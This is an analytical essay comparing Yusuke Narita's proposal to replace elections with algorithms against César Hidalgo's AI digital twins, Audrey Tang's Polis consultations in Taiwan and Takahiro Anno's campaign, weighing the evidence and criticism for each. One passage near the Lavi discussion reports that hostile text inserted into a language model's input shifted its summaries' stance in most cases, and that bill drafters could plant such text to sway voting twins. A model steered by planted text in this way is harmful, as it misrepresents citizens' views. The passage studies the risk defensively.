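# Yusuke Narita's algorithmic democracy compared with the proposals of César Hidalgo, Audrey Tang and Takahiro Anno

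## What does Yusuke Narita propose in place of elections, and why?

Yusuke Narita is a Japanese economist and data scientist who works at Yale University and heads a company in Japan. In his first book, *Democracy in the 22nd Century* (2022), a bestseller in Japan, he argues that algorithms using data about people's behaviour should take over most of the work of elections and politicians.

Three other proposals use software differently. César Hidalgo, in the talk *A bold idea to replace politicians*, suggested giving every citizen a digital twin, a personal AI representative that predicts how that citizen would vote. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, promoted online consultations that use Polis. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* explains that this tool lets participants vote on each other's statements and maps the clusters of opinion. Takahiro Anno, who used AI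 to collect and sort voters' views, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 without the backing of any established party and won more than 150,000 votes, according to Schneier and Sanders (2026) in *Rewiring Democracy Now*.

These proposals differ on what counts as evidence of what people want. Economists separate stated preferences, which people express in a vote, a survey or a petition, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what people do. A commuter may tell a pollster that cycle lanes matter most and then drive to work every day. The driving could mean that the commuter dislikes cycling, or only that the road is too dangerous for it, and an observer can't tell which from the behaviour alone. Tang's consultations and Anno's campaign rely on what people choose to say. Narita also wants to use what they do, including things they do with no political purpose.

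### The growth figures

Narita came to his proposal by studying economic growth. In *The Future of Democracy*, a newspaper column of August 2021, he described an analysis he had done with Ayumi Sudo, a student at Yale. They found that democracies had grown more slowly than autocracies since the start of the century, and had suffered more COVID-19 deaths and steeper recessions in 2020. The pattern held with or without China and the G7 countries. Narita's explanation was that epidemics, the IT business and online information all tend to grow explosively, faster than ordinary people can follow, and that a government that has to consider public opinion cannot keep up.

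The underlying paper has gone through several versions. *Curse of Democracy* (Narita and Sudo, 2021) originally covered only 2020. It found that democracies did worse because their early containment measures were weaker and narrower, while the speed of introducing them made little difference. This fits poorly with the idea that democracies do worse because they are slow. The September 2021 revision added growth over 2001–2020. The newest version, *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (Narita, 2025), has the fullest figures.

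It covers 159 countries and scores each on an index of electoral democracy, which combines clean elections, suffrage, and freedom of association and expression. One standard deviation on this index is roughly the distance from Mozambique to Mexico, or from Mexico to Denmark. Countries that scored one standard deviation higher tended to have annual GDP growth 1.6 percentage points lower in 2001–2019, when average growth in the sample was 3.8%.

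That is only a correlation, and there is an obvious rival explanation. Rich countries are more often democratic, and rich countries may grow slowly for reasons unconnected with politics. Narita therefore uses instrumental variables. An instrument is something that affects how democratic a country is and has no other route to its growth today. The calculation runs in two stages:

Democracyᵢ = α₁ + β₁Zᵢ + γ₁Xᵢ + ε₁ᵢ

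Growthᵢ = α₂ + β₂Democracyᵢ + γ₂Xᵢ + ε₂ᵢ

Here Z is the instrument, X is a set of control variables such as climate and median age, and the second equation uses the democracy score predicted by the first. β₂ is the coefficient of interest. Narita takes five instruments from earlier research on institutions. The best known is the death rate among European colonists, who set up institutions for extracting wealth where many of them died and more protective ones where they survived, a difference that lasted.

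| Instrument | Countries | Effect on annual growth, 2001–2019 | Same, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among European settlers | 81 | −2.5 (0.3) | −4.2 (2.7) |
| Population density in the 1500s | 86 | −2.2 (0.4) | −3.1 (0.6) |
| British legal origin | 90 | −1.8 (0.5) | −1.8 (1.3) |
| Share speaking English or another major European language | 132 | −1.0 (0.9) | −1.1 (0.6) |
| Crops and minerals | 138 | −2.2 (0.5) | −1.6 (0.6) |

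The effects are in percentage points per standard deviation of democracy, with standard errors in brackets. The median effect is −2.2, and for 2020–2022 it is −0.9. For the pandemic, Narita estimates 22.4 additional excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal years) per 100,000 people.

### From correlation to cause

All ten estimates are negative, which is some evidence of harm, but they are less certain than the median suggests. Narita writes that all five strategies indicate significant harm, yet the language estimate is barely larger than its standard error, and with controls added, only the estimates based on population density and on crops and minerals remain significant at the 5% level. Narita also applied two recent methods that allow for some instruments being invalid. For growth in 2001–2019, these methods produced seven estimates, all negative, of which two were statistically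 significant.

The estimated effect also seems too large for a form of government to have by itself. Narita puts China and the United States three standard deviations apart, so the estimate, taken literally, implies that the American political system reduces annual growth by 6.6 percentage points.

Narita defends the instruments by arguing that each is probably biased in a different direction, so their agreement is reassuring. But they might share a flaw. Shiota (2022), in *Does democracy cause slower economic growth in the 21st century*, a blog post about the 2021 version, points out that all of them also predict which countries are rich. Narita controls for income and finds little change, but Shiota argues that this control creates a new problem. If a country's income comes either from a favourable colonial history or from natural resources, then among equally rich countries, those without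 the favourable history will tend to be the ones with oil or minerals. Resource-rich states tend to concentrate power, and they boom when commodity prices are high. Prices were low in the 1980s and 1990s and high in the two decades after, which would produce the same reversal that Narita and Sudo attributed to democracy. Shiota drew diagrams but ran no regressions, so this remains a suspicion. However, the 2025 version does not control for resource income, and one of the instruments is whether a country mines copper or silver.

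The best-known opposing result comes from Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*. They follow countries over time to remove permanent differences between them, and they account for the path GDP was already on. Countries that became democratic had GDP per capita about 20% higher in the long run. In an earlier summary, the World Economic Forum's *Does democracy boost economic growth?* (2014), the same team describes the data as covering 1960–2010 and the long run as roughly thirty years. Spread evenly over thirty years, the 20% gain is about 0.6 percentage points of extra growth a year.

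The two findings conflict less than their titles do, because they address different questions and periods. Acemoglu and colleagues study what happens when a country becomes democratic, using mostly twentieth-century cases. Narita studies how countries that were already democratic in 2000 did afterwards, and he finds no significant harm from democracy for 1981–2000. The cleanest test would be to apply Acemoglu and colleagues' method to this century alone. Narita tried this and calls the result inconclusive, with some sign in the estimates of a weaker benefit after 2000.

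Later work complicates both positions. *The Political U* (Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio, 2026) extended the same framework to about 170 countries over 1960–2024 and separated out hybrid regimes, which are neither full democracies nor full autocracies and had GDP per capita about 20% below either. If that is right, a straight line poorly describes the effect of more democracy, although Narita reports that the raw relationship between democracy and growth sloped downward across the whole range after 2000.

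Narita answers one common complaint well, which is that autocracies exaggerate their growth. The Loop's *Playing the long game* makes this point in arguing that democracy more likely than not helps. Satellite measurements of light at night are much harder to fake, and growth in night-time light shows a similar penalty for democracies, 2.3 percentage points over 2001–2013. His account of the mechanism is less convincing in places. He finds that investment, trade and school enrolment grew more slowly in democracies, whereas Acemoglu told MIT News for *Democracy fosters economic growth* that democracies invest more broadly in health and human capital. But enrolment cannot grow much where nearly every child already goes to school.

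The correlation for this century is robust, but causation is unproven. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on Economic Growth* (2025) falls roughly in the middle of the range of views. It reports that democracies have no general growth advantage but grow more steadily, and that causation is still disputed.

The dispute has limited bearing on Narita's proposal, because the regressions compare more democratic countries with less democratic ones. None of the countries in the data let an algorithm govern, so even a sound estimate would not show whether algorithms do better than parliaments. The 2025 paper also finds that democracy slowed the growth of carbon emissions and, before the pandemic, of the top 1% income share, and it states that Narita does not argue "that democracy is undesirable overall".

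### Struggle, flight, and a new design

The book considers three responses. The first, which Narita calls struggle, is to repair the present system. His column suggests tying politicians' pay or re-election to results such as GDP growth, and setting term limits or a retirement age so that they worry less about public opinion. The public policy scholar Kazuya Sugitani, in his review of the book, *成田悠輔 著『22世紀の民主主義』* (2023), adds media regulation, electoral reforms to narrow the gap between generations, and electronic voting. Narita sees some merit in these reforms but little hope that they will be adopted, since the people who would have to change the rules won under them.

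Flight means leaving for "democracy havens," which Narita imagines would compete like companies to attract citizens, perhaps on floating platforms like those the Seasteading Institute plans. Tax havens are a precedent and already hold about 10% of the world's financial assets, according to his column. The book treats the idea as interesting but ultimately as running away from the problem.

Narita calls his alternative to elections unconscious data democracy. It grew out of his earlier criticism of evidence-based policymaking, which means choosing among policies by their measured effects on a goal that someone has already set. The practice is not yet firmly established in Japan, as Keizai Seminar's *エビデンスは社会を良くできるのか？* (2024) observes. Narita attacked it in a 2019 article whose title translates as "Against 'evidence-based policy'". According to Sugitani, he objected that the goal still depends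 on unstable political wishes, so the evidence ends up making whoever is in power look good. He wanted evidence to be used in forming the goals too, an idea that becomes "evidence-based goal discovery" and "evidence-based value judgement" in the book.

The design then works roughly as follows.

The data come from the internet, surveillance cameras and many other sources. Kyosuke Mido (御堂恭介), in a prize-winning student review of *22世紀の民主主義*, says that elections remain one of the data sources, but a poor one, because a vote for a candidate gives little detail about what the voter wants. Narita also uses the phrase "democracy without elections", which is consistent with this if voting continues but no longer decides who governs.

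Algorithms next infer from the data which issues people care about and how they trade one off against another. nishio (2023), in notes on *Democracy in the 22nd Century*, describes the idea as fully automated broad listening, which means using software to collect and summarise the views of large numbers of people. The description suits the automation, but it fits the inputs less well because they include surveillance camera footage, which people don't provide to express their views.

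Finally the system selects policies by their measured effects on those goals. A formula makes the structure plainer. It is this text's own formalisation and does not come from Narita:

choose the policy p that maximises Σₖ wₖ · E[Yₖ | p]

Yₖ is the outcome on goal k, such as health or income, E[Yₖ | p] is the expected outcome if the government adopts policy p, and wₖ is the weight on that goal. Ordinary evidence-based policymaking estimates the expected outcomes and leaves the weights to politicians. Narita proposes that algorithms also infer the weights.

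Suppose a town can afford either a clinic or a bus line. On a common scale, the clinic scores 5 for health and 1 for travel, and the bus line scores 2 and 5. If the data give health a weight of 0.6 and travel a weight of 0.4, the clinic wins 3.4 to 3.2. With equal weights, the bus line wins 3.5 to 3.0.

Narita has done serious technical work on the part of the formula that concerns effects. In *自然実験としてのアルゴリズム* ("Algorithms as natural experiments") he starts from the fact that decision algorithms produce small accidental experiments. If a programme admits everyone who scores above a cut-off, people just above and just below it are nearly alike, and comparing them shows what the programme does. Researchers can therefore use data from an old algorithm to predict how a new one would perform, without running a new trial. On part of the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, the method helped raise clicks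 on recommended clothes by about 40%, and Narita proposes using it for public policy. It might well work for decisions such as who is eligible for a subsidy. But a fashion site's goal is set in advance, and clicks can be measured almost at once. The new part of Narita's political proposal is inferring the weights, and no comparable trial has tested that.

Once the algorithm calculates both goals and policies, it no longer matters whether politicians are good at governing. Anyone could hold the job, even a mascot, which explains the subtitle's claim that elections become algorithms and politicians become cats. Neither Sugitani nor Mido mentions a popular veto over the algorithm's choices. A veto could be added without changing the other steps, since it would come after the choice, but it would make the result much less automatic.

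### Azuma's earlier version

According to Sugitani, Narita admits that the idea is not especially new. The closest earlier version is in *General Will 2.0*, a 2011 book by the philosopher Hiroki Azuma. Jean-Jacques Rousseau had written that the general will is what remains of all citizens' private wills after the pluses and minuses cancel. In *Rousseau meets Azuma*, an invented conversation between the two thinkers with references to Azuma's text, Roth and Schäfer explain how Azuma took this almost literally. In his account, people now unintentionally leave records of their wishes across the internet, and software can find the patterns in them, producing a general will that exists as data. Azuma also used the term "unconscious democracy".

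Azuma wrote the book as a series of essays over more than a year. He began with a politics built entirely on such data, but by the end he had a government standing between the database and ordinary public debate, with each restraining the other. The data bring in wishes that debate misses, and debate keeps decisions from resting on the data alone. Narita's version, as Sugitani summarises it, needs neither elections nor deliberation, which puts it closer to Azuma's starting position.

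Roth and Schäfer's Rousseau also asks whether anyone is entitled to treat a chat among friends as a political statement without consulting the people who wrote it. Mido raises a related legal concern. A system that reads everybody's behaviour makes participation half compulsory, and if citizens have a right to stay out of politics, such a system would infringe that right.

### Sugitani's objections

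Sugitani takes the book seriously, praising its references and its data, and raises three problems.

One problem is instability. Narita faults elections for being slow and for reflecting a skewed sample of opinion, but Sugitani wonders whether slowness is only a fault. A system that displays public opinion in real time may show it changing from day to day, and the government may end up unable to decide anything. Azuma himself made a similar point in a 2019 discussion. In the example of the clinic and the bus line, the decision flips when the weight on health falls below about 0.57, and a bad week of traffic could push it that low. Sugitani concedes that careful choices about how far to make opinion visible might avoid the problem. One way would be to average opinion over a year, but somebody would have to choose that period, and a longer average would lose more of Narita's advantage in speed.

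The objection about values is more fundamental. Sugitani's example is Article 9 of Japan's constitution, which renounces war, and which one camp has long wanted to amend and another to keep. Evidence can help with part of the dispute, such as how dangerous Japan's neighbourhood is, but no measurement of effects will settle what kind of country Japan should be or how to regard the last war. Under Narita's design, the algorithm would infer what people value and decide accordingly. Sugitani anticipates this answer and objects that polls on amendment are often close to even and could swing in an international crisis, so Japan would rewrite its constitution whenever the mood shifted. An algorithm might also learn accurately what most people feel about Article 9 without settling whether they are right, which is what the two camps are arguing about.

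Sugitani's last objection is nihilism, in Friedrich Nietzsche's sense of a society that has lost any values to hold on to, where satisfying desires becomes the purpose of life. Sugitani thinks a government that reads off people's preferences and fulfils them as fast as possible is the ideal of such a society, and would probably make its condition worse. This objection is the hardest of the three to assess. Elections don't test whether voters want good things either, and Sugitani grants that democracy itself has no standard for judging the popular will. But elections require people to stop occasionally and make up their minds, usually after some argument, and unconscious data democracy removes the occasion for it.

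Narita's 2025 paper touches on this but does not develop it. Its conclusion does not mention algorithms, but it argues against preferring autocracy partly because democracy "has normative and procedural virtues", whatever its economic results. If participation is one of those virtues, the design in his book gives up much of it, and Narita would need to explain what makes up for the loss.

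## Could a digital twin vote for each citizen, as César Hidalgo suggests?

Narita's design would leave citizens with little reason to vote. Hidalgo wants them to take part in far more decisions than they do now. Because they don't have the time, he proposes using software, an idea he calls augmented democracy. A digital twin would predict its owner's vote and could then either advise the owner or cast the vote itself.

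### The attention argument

In his talk, Hidalgo calls it naive to expect citizens to vote on every law themselves, because there is too much to decide. During the two years of the 114th US Congress, the House considered more than 6,000 bills and the Senate more than 3,000, or over eighty a week in total. He thinks newspapers and social media can't solve this because they give people even more to read. He also rejects liquid democracy, in which people lend their vote to someone they trust, who may lend it to someone else. A few people then end up deciding for everyone else, much as representatives do now.

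In *Augmented Democracy*, the question-and-answer page that accompanies the talk, Hidalgo cites two existing schemes as evidence. Decide Madrid lets residents vote on how to spend public money (€30 million in the round he mentions), but few proposals receive more than a few dozen votes. Chile's Senador Virtual has let the public vote on simple questions about Senate bills for more than a decade, but each bill attracts only a few thousand votes.

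Both cases show that giving people a vote does not make them use it. They are weaker evidence that people don't vote because they lack time. Some may not be interested in the subject, or may doubt that anyone will act on the result. A digital twin would cast votes for them too, but it would not make them more interested.

### From personal data to a predicted vote

Users would supply their data voluntarily and could withdraw it at any time. Some of it would be active, such as answers to questionnaires. The rest would be passive, meaning data people already generate for other purposes, such as what they read, buy and post. Narita would use similar passive data, but Hidalgo would let users decide whether to share it.

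Each user keeps the data in a personal store, at home or with a provider of their choice. Hidalgo compares this to email, which many organisations run and nobody controls as a whole. The user then picks a prediction algorithm from an open market and can switch at any time. The algorithm uses the user's data and information about a bill to predict how the user would vote. It might also show which parts of the bill the user would dislike and which data led to the prediction. The user corrects wrong predictions, and the corrections become new training data. Individual predictions stay private, but the system publishes aggregate figures, such as the predicted support for a bill and the accuracy of each algorithm.

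Users choose how closely to supervise their twins. They can leave the twin on autopilot, have it ask before every decision, or choose something in between. Supervision brings back the attention problem, because checking a twin's vote on a bill properly means understanding the bill. The people with the least time will therefore correct their twins least.

The talk's title refers to replacing politicians, and Hidalgo imagines a senate with as many software senators as there are citizens. On the question-and-answer page, however, he writes that he does not propose replacing present democracies and wants "unofficial and non-binding" experiments, which a university, a newspaper or a charity might run. The two positions are compatible if the senate is a distant goal and the experiments are meant to test whether it is a good one. He also considered the technology unready, remarking that of the three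 "personal robots" in his home (a voice assistant, a social robot and a coffee machine), the coffee machine got the most use. He expects the idea to seem obvious to young adults only in 30 to 40 years.

### The Brazilian experiment

Hidalgo first tested digital twins with language models in a 2024 paper with Gudiño and Grandi, *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*. They used data from Brazucracia, a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election and asked visitors which of two policy proposals they preferred, for example curbing tax evasion or privatising more state companies. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of the candidates Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, Jair Bolsonaro and Ciro Gomes. The data contain 8,719 choices by 267 volunteers, about 33 each.

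The researchers randomly split the participants in half. They fine-tuned six language models, retraining part of each on data from the first half. Each training example gave a participant's age, sex, education, location and political leaning, along with a pair of proposals and the one the participant chose. Every pair appeared in both orders, because language models tend to favour an option for its position. The models then predicted the choices of the second half.

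LLaMA-2 did best, with 76.7% correct, followed by GPT-3.5 Turbo with 70.4% and Mistral and Falcon with about 69%. BERT, an older and simpler model, scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

It is fairer to compare the twin with a prediction based only on party loyalty. The study's "bundle rule" is to predict that people always prefer their own candidate's proposals. The name refers to a candidate's programme, which is a bundle of proposals that voters have to accept or reject together. Suppose a voter sees ten pairs of proposals, each with one from her candidate and one from a rival, and prefers her candidate's proposal in seven of them. The bundle rule predicts her choices correctly 70% of the time using only the fact that she supports that candidate, so a twin that also scores 70% is no more accurate.

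The models did better than the bundle rule in 21 of 24 comparisons across all combinations of model, voter group and candidate. For left-wing participants and Lula's proposals, for example, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model at least 80%. The models were also right 65–77% of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate, where party loyalty can't predict the choice.

The models were given only demographic descriptions of the people in the second half, and none of their choices, so they were hardly personal twins. Two liberal 26-year-old men with master's degrees in Rio de Janeiro would have received identical predictions. The experiment shows that a language model can learn what such men tend to prefer, but not that it can tell them apart.

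The results for the whole group are more impressive. The researchers calculated a win rate for each proposal i:

Wᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ / Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the number of times participants chose proposal i over proposal j, so a proposal that won every comparison would score 1. The researchers then checked how well a small sample could reproduce the win rates of all 267 people, using R², which is 100% when the two sets of rates are perfectly correlated. A random 5% of participants, about 13 people, gave an R² of roughly 30%. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the others, from a model trained on those 13, raised R² to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points. In a further test, they also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo some of each person's own choices, which is closer to a real twin, and the gain was larger.

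All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for graduates than for non-graduates, even after the researchers balanced the training data. Reversing the order of two proposals sometimes changed the answer in more than 30% of cases. Gudiño and colleagues called the models "only mildly accurate" for individuals in the first preprint, and concluded in the final version that language models are not ready for use in full systems of this kind.

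### How accurate twins can get a vote wrong

R² is a suitable measure for ranking proposals, but the result of a vote on a bill depends on whether support is above or below 50%, and even very accurate twins can get that wrong.

Suppose that 520 of 1,000 voters support a bill. Their digital twins wrongly predict the votes of 10% of the supporters, which is 52 people, and 2% of the opponents, about 10 people. Roughly 94% of the predictions are right, but measured support is 520 − 52 + 10 = 478, or 47.8%, so the bill fails even though a majority supports it.

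In general, if a share s of voters support the bill, and the twins misread a share a of supporters and b of opponents, measured support is

m = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

If the twins instead get 30% of each side wrong, m is 50.8% and the bill passes, even though the predictions are only 70% accurate. In a close vote, the most important factor is whether the errors fall more heavily on one side. The Brazilian models give some reason to expect that they would. On a bill that divides left from right, twins that predict conservatives' votes less accurately would tend to undercount the conservative side.

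One remedy is to ask a random sample of citizens how they would really vote, estimate a and b from their answers, and correct the total. But the errors could differ from bill to bill, so each bill would need its own survey, and a close result would need a large sample. These surveys would then provide much of the information the twins are meant to provide.

### Where accuracy stands in 2026

Later researchers have given twins much more personal information. In 2024, J. S. Park and colleagues built agents from interviews and survey answers and tested them on the General Social Survey, a broad American questionnaire. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives their normalised accuracy as 0.86, against 0.74 for agents with only demographic information. Normalised accuracy is a twin's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers when asked again. On economic games, where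 people make choices instead of reporting opinions, normalised accuracy was 0.66.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites a similar figure from another benchmark, whose twins were 71.7% accurate, or about 87.7% of the human level. This implies that people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time. Some of a twin's apparent mistakes may therefore be on questions the person would answer differently if asked again.

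It is less clear how much the personal information contributes. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins with full personal data scored 0.748 and twins with demographics alone scored 0.746, a difference that was not statistically significant. Random guessing scored 0.629 because the measure gives credit for answers close to the right one. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, found that many models stayed close to the population average, so a low average error did not prove that they were predicting individual people's answers. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

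The better twins match people's survey answers about 86–88% as well as people match their own when asked again. Information about the individual added 12 points in Park's study and nothing measurable in *Funhouse Mirrors*, though the two used different questions and scoring. Neither tested votes on actual bills, which are longer and less familiar than survey questions. The benefit of individual information matters a great deal for Hidalgo's proposal, because a twin that mostly reproduces the views of its owner's demographic group offers little that an opinion poll does not.

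### Letting the twins vote first

Hans Gersbach, a macroeconomist at ETH Zurich, and his colleague César Martinelli would give twins a smaller role, according to Swissinfo's *Digital citizens could shake up democracy in Switzerland and beyond*. In their two-round referendum, the twins vote first, and the result is public but not binding. After a debate, citizens vote themselves and can change the choice their twin made. Martinelli has in mind local questions, which Swiss and Californian voters often decide with little help from media focused on national politics.

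Swissinfo raises the worry that people may not bother to override their twin's decision. Martinelli answers that humans still make the final decision. How much this protects people depends on what happens if they do nothing in the second round. If the twin's vote stands, its errors count in full for the people who pay least attention. If it lapses, low turnout remains a problem. The published first result could also mislead people in the debate, as the 47.8% in the example would.

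Gersbach also proposes Assessment Voting, in which a random but representative group of citizens votes first. It would start the same debate without modelling anyone, and statisticians know how to estimate the error of a random sample. Hidalgo welcomed the proposal for digital twins and told Swissinfo that people should encourage such experiments.

### Calvo's and Lavi's concerns

The ethicist Patrici Calvo, who has worked with Hidalgo, is a partly sympathetic critic. Their joint introduction, *The Dawn of Digital Democracy* (Hidalgo and Calvo, 2021), names corruption, nepotism and populism among the problems of modern democracies. In *Gemelos digitales y democracia* ("Digital twins and democracy"), Calvo (2022) accepts that twins could increase participation but raises four worries about AI in politics that also apply to twins.

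Algorithms may erase the boundary between public and private life by taking in data regardless of its source. Hidalgo's response is to keep each person's data in a personal store and give them the right to withdraw. This addresses the problem of one company holding everybody's data, but thieves would still have reason to target a personal store if its data could be used to predict the owner's vote.

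Calvo also fears that whoever can read people's inner preferences can steer them. Citing a newspaper investigation, Calvo maintains that targeted messages swayed millions of undecided voters in the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American election, but that is weak evidence for so large an effect. Hidalgo makes a related argument against the present system, that a representative is a single target for anyone who wants to capture a democracy.

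A third worry is that people become mere sources of data, valued for what they generate. Hidalgo does not address this directly.

Calvo's last concern is that adding up preferences will replace discussion, which may change people's minds. Hidalgo replies that he never wants to "offload the democratic process to a senate of digital twins" and that predicted results could start debates. He adds that if only 30% supported a bill, 25% rejected it and the rest abstained, its authors would still have to rewrite it. This reply is persuasive for an unofficial experiment but harder to reconcile with the autopilot in his talk, because a citizen whose twin votes unsupervised has no need to join the debate. Calvo would require regular public reports on which algorithms a system uses, what they do and what complaints they have caused.

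Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes nearly the same system as Hidalgo and acknowledges its problems. One is that people who bear no responsibility for the outcome may give careless opinions, so constitutional questions would need a separate procedure. Another is that outsiders might manipulate the agents directly. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, provides some evidence from a related task, in which a language model wrote joint statements from the opinions of participants in a British deliberation. Inserting hostile text changed the statement's stance in 57.9% of cases, and a set of defences reduced this to 20.2%. If twins read every bill, the people who draft bills could insert similar text. Hidalgo's market of competing algorithms might limit the damage if the same text did not work on most of them.

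On privacy, Lavi suggests that people care less about political anonymity than they once did, and would need it less where power is widely shared. The second claim assumes the system has already succeeded. Lavi's greatest worry is that only powerful people could introduce a system that takes their power away. Hidalgo avoids this problem at first, because a library can run a trial without a politician's permission, but he would face it once the votes had to count.

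Gudiño-Rosero, who ran the Brazilian tests with Hidalgo, now argues against handing political decisions to autonomous AI, partly because citizens who trust their twins may stop trying to understand what they are voting on. If personal twins prove too hard to govern, Gudiño-Rosero suggests modelling elected politicians instead, using their public speeches and votes.

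## What did Taiwan and Takahiro Anno's campaign use AI for?

Hidalgo would have software vote for citizens who lack the time. Tang's complaint is that elections ask citizens for too little information, too rarely. Choosing one of eight candidates conveys three bits, because three yes-or-no answers can identify one option in eight, and Tang points out that the voter then waits four years to send any more. A referendum on five questions adds five bits. Government decisions affect people all the time, so Tang compares democracy to an internet connection with fast downloads and almost no uploads. Pandemics and AI-generated scams change daily, and a government that hears from voters every four years can't adjust in time.

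The arithmetic is right if only ballots count. People also answer polls, sign petitions and write to their representatives, although officials can ignore most of this. Narita has a similar complaint about slowness but would get the missing information from data about people's behaviour. Tang wants people to supply it deliberately through what Tang calls digital democracy, in which many people use digital tools to propose, discuss and rate policies, and officials receive the results.

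Taiwan has two main platforms for consulting the public. Volunteers from g0v, a group of civic-minded programmers, set up vTaiwan after the Sunflower Movement, the 2014 protests in which students occupied parliament over a trade agreement with China. Its organisers explain an issue in plain language, collect opinions online with Polis, and bring the people affected together in person before officials draft a rule. According to Participedia, the government has to back an issue before vTaiwan takes it forward.

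Join, the government's own platform, accepts petitions. Bertelsmann Stiftung describes one from a group of businesswomen who wanted better access to menstrual products, particularly online. It gathered 6,100 supporters in two weeks, and the authorities approved the proposal in March 2017.

### How Polis finds agreement

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who helped build the tool, explain its method in *Polis*. Organisers ask an open question and add a few initial statements. Participants see one short statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements but can't reply to anyone else's, which leaves little room for quarrels.

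The software records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. If someone has not seen a statement, the software fills in the average vote on it. It drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, then compresses the table into a two-dimensional map that places people who vote alike close together. Finally, a clustering algorithm divides the people on the map into two to five groups.

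Polis does all this using only the pattern of votes. It does not process the text of the statements, so it worked in Chinese without any adaptation. It is AI in the older sense of machine learning, and its basic method does not use language models.

To find common ground, Polis gives each statement s a score that multiplies the rates of agreement across the groups:

C(s) = Π₉ P₉(s), where P₉(s) = (1 + A₉) / (2 + N₉)

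The subscript 9 stands for any one group, A₉ is the number of its members who agree with the statement, and N₉ is the number who voted on it. The added 1 and 2 set the rate at one half before anyone has voted and have little effect in large groups.

Suppose there are two groups, of 800 and 200 people. If 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller one support a statement, it has 74% support overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A statement with 65% support in each group is less popular overall but scores about 0.42. The score protects minorities from being outvoted, but it also lets 200 people block a statement that most participants like from the list of agreed points.

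The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. If it had sorted the same votes into three groups, each with 65% support for the statement, the score would be 0.27. Polis updates its groups continuously, starting each time from the previous result. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, an independent study of 119 Polis conversations, Gelauff (2026) recalculated the groups from the final votes alone. The number of groups differed in 42 of the 112 conversations where the comparison was possible. Neither number is necessarily right, so finding two groups is weaker evidence than it seems that the public has two camps.

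By Tang's measure, Polis collects far more than an election does. The median conversation in Gelauff's data had 32.5 votes per participant, each with three possible answers, which gives at most about 51 bits per participant. But the software also influences the results by choosing which statements people see. Since 2018, except while a bug disabled the feature, it has been designed to favour statements that others agree with. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supports gets 121 times the priority of an equally distinctive one that everyone rejects. Some of the consensus in a Polis report may therefore come from the choice of statements. Gelauff also cites a randomised trial in which people felt better represented by a summary from a voting-theory algorithm than by one from Polis.

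### From Uber to online alcohol sales

vTaiwan's best-known consultation took place in 2015, after Uber's arrival had caused conflict with taxi drivers. Facilitators invited drivers from both sides as well as passengers, and advertised on Facebook to reach other people. Nearly 2,000 people took part, and 100 of them wrote almost 200 statements. Moderators cut these to 98 by removing unclear, irrelevant and repetitive ones, and the seven-vote rule reduced the participants to 1,238.

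Polis found one group in favour of Uber and one against. Both supported liability insurance for drivers, fair regulation, and using Uber's arrival to improve taxis. The wording of statements mattered, as Uber's opponents tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers have bad manners but didn't dispute that taxi services could be better.

*Sorting a Public?*, an academic study of the same consultation, criticises the division into two sides and finds more nuanced positions in the statements. Figures from Small and colleagues give this some support. The map's first dimension captured 22% of the variation in votes and its second captured 6.2%, so the map left out more than 70%. Polis also always sorts participants into at least two groups, even where opinion is fairly uniform.

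Small and colleagues do not connect the agreement on Uber to a specific law. The link to legislation is clearer for online alcohol sales, which about 450 people discussed on vTaiwan starting in March 2016. They recommended limiting sales to a few platforms, requiring credit cards, and having buyers collect orders from convenience stores, where staff could check their age. By late April the government had put the suggestions into a draft bill, MIT Technology Review reported.

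By vTaiwan's own count, which Democracy Technologies cites, it discussed 26 issues between 2015 and 2018, and 80% of them led to decisive government action. But the government had backed these issues before the consultations began, so it would probably have acted on many of them anyway. Wu Min Hsuan, a Sunflower Movement activist, complained to MIT Technology Review that the government had not tried vTaiwan on larger questions such as pension reform, and said the platform "needs real power".

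### The 2024 assembly and the fraud law

By 2023, criminals were advertising fake investments on social media under the names of celebrities such as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Tang, then digital minister, held an online assembly on 23 March 2024 that used a different method from Polis. Its official subject was how large platforms should use AI to keep information trustworthy, a broader question than fraud.

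The recruitment figures come from the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*. The organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and received 1,760 usable replies, a response rate below 1%. They chose people from among the respondents to match the population by sex, age and region. The 447 people who attended included some recruited for their work in the digital industry. The organisers divided all the attendees into 44 groups of about ten.

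AI software from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran the discussions without human moderators. It timed speakers, encouraged quiet people to talk and transcribed what they said. Language models then summarised the transcripts and helped find packages of measures that would please most people a little and make almost nobody very unhappy, as Tang explained in an interview on archive.tw.

Participants answered the same survey before and after the discussions. These are some of the results:

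| Proposal | Support afterwards | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should detect AI-generated content | 89% | +2.6 |
| The government should heavily fine platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| Platforms should suspend users who seriously violate standards | 86.9% | −4.9 |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 55.6% | −27.5 |

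Support for disclosing algorithms fell, which suggests that people changed their minds after hearing the arguments. An ordinary poll would not have shown this change. Most of the other answers moved only a few points.

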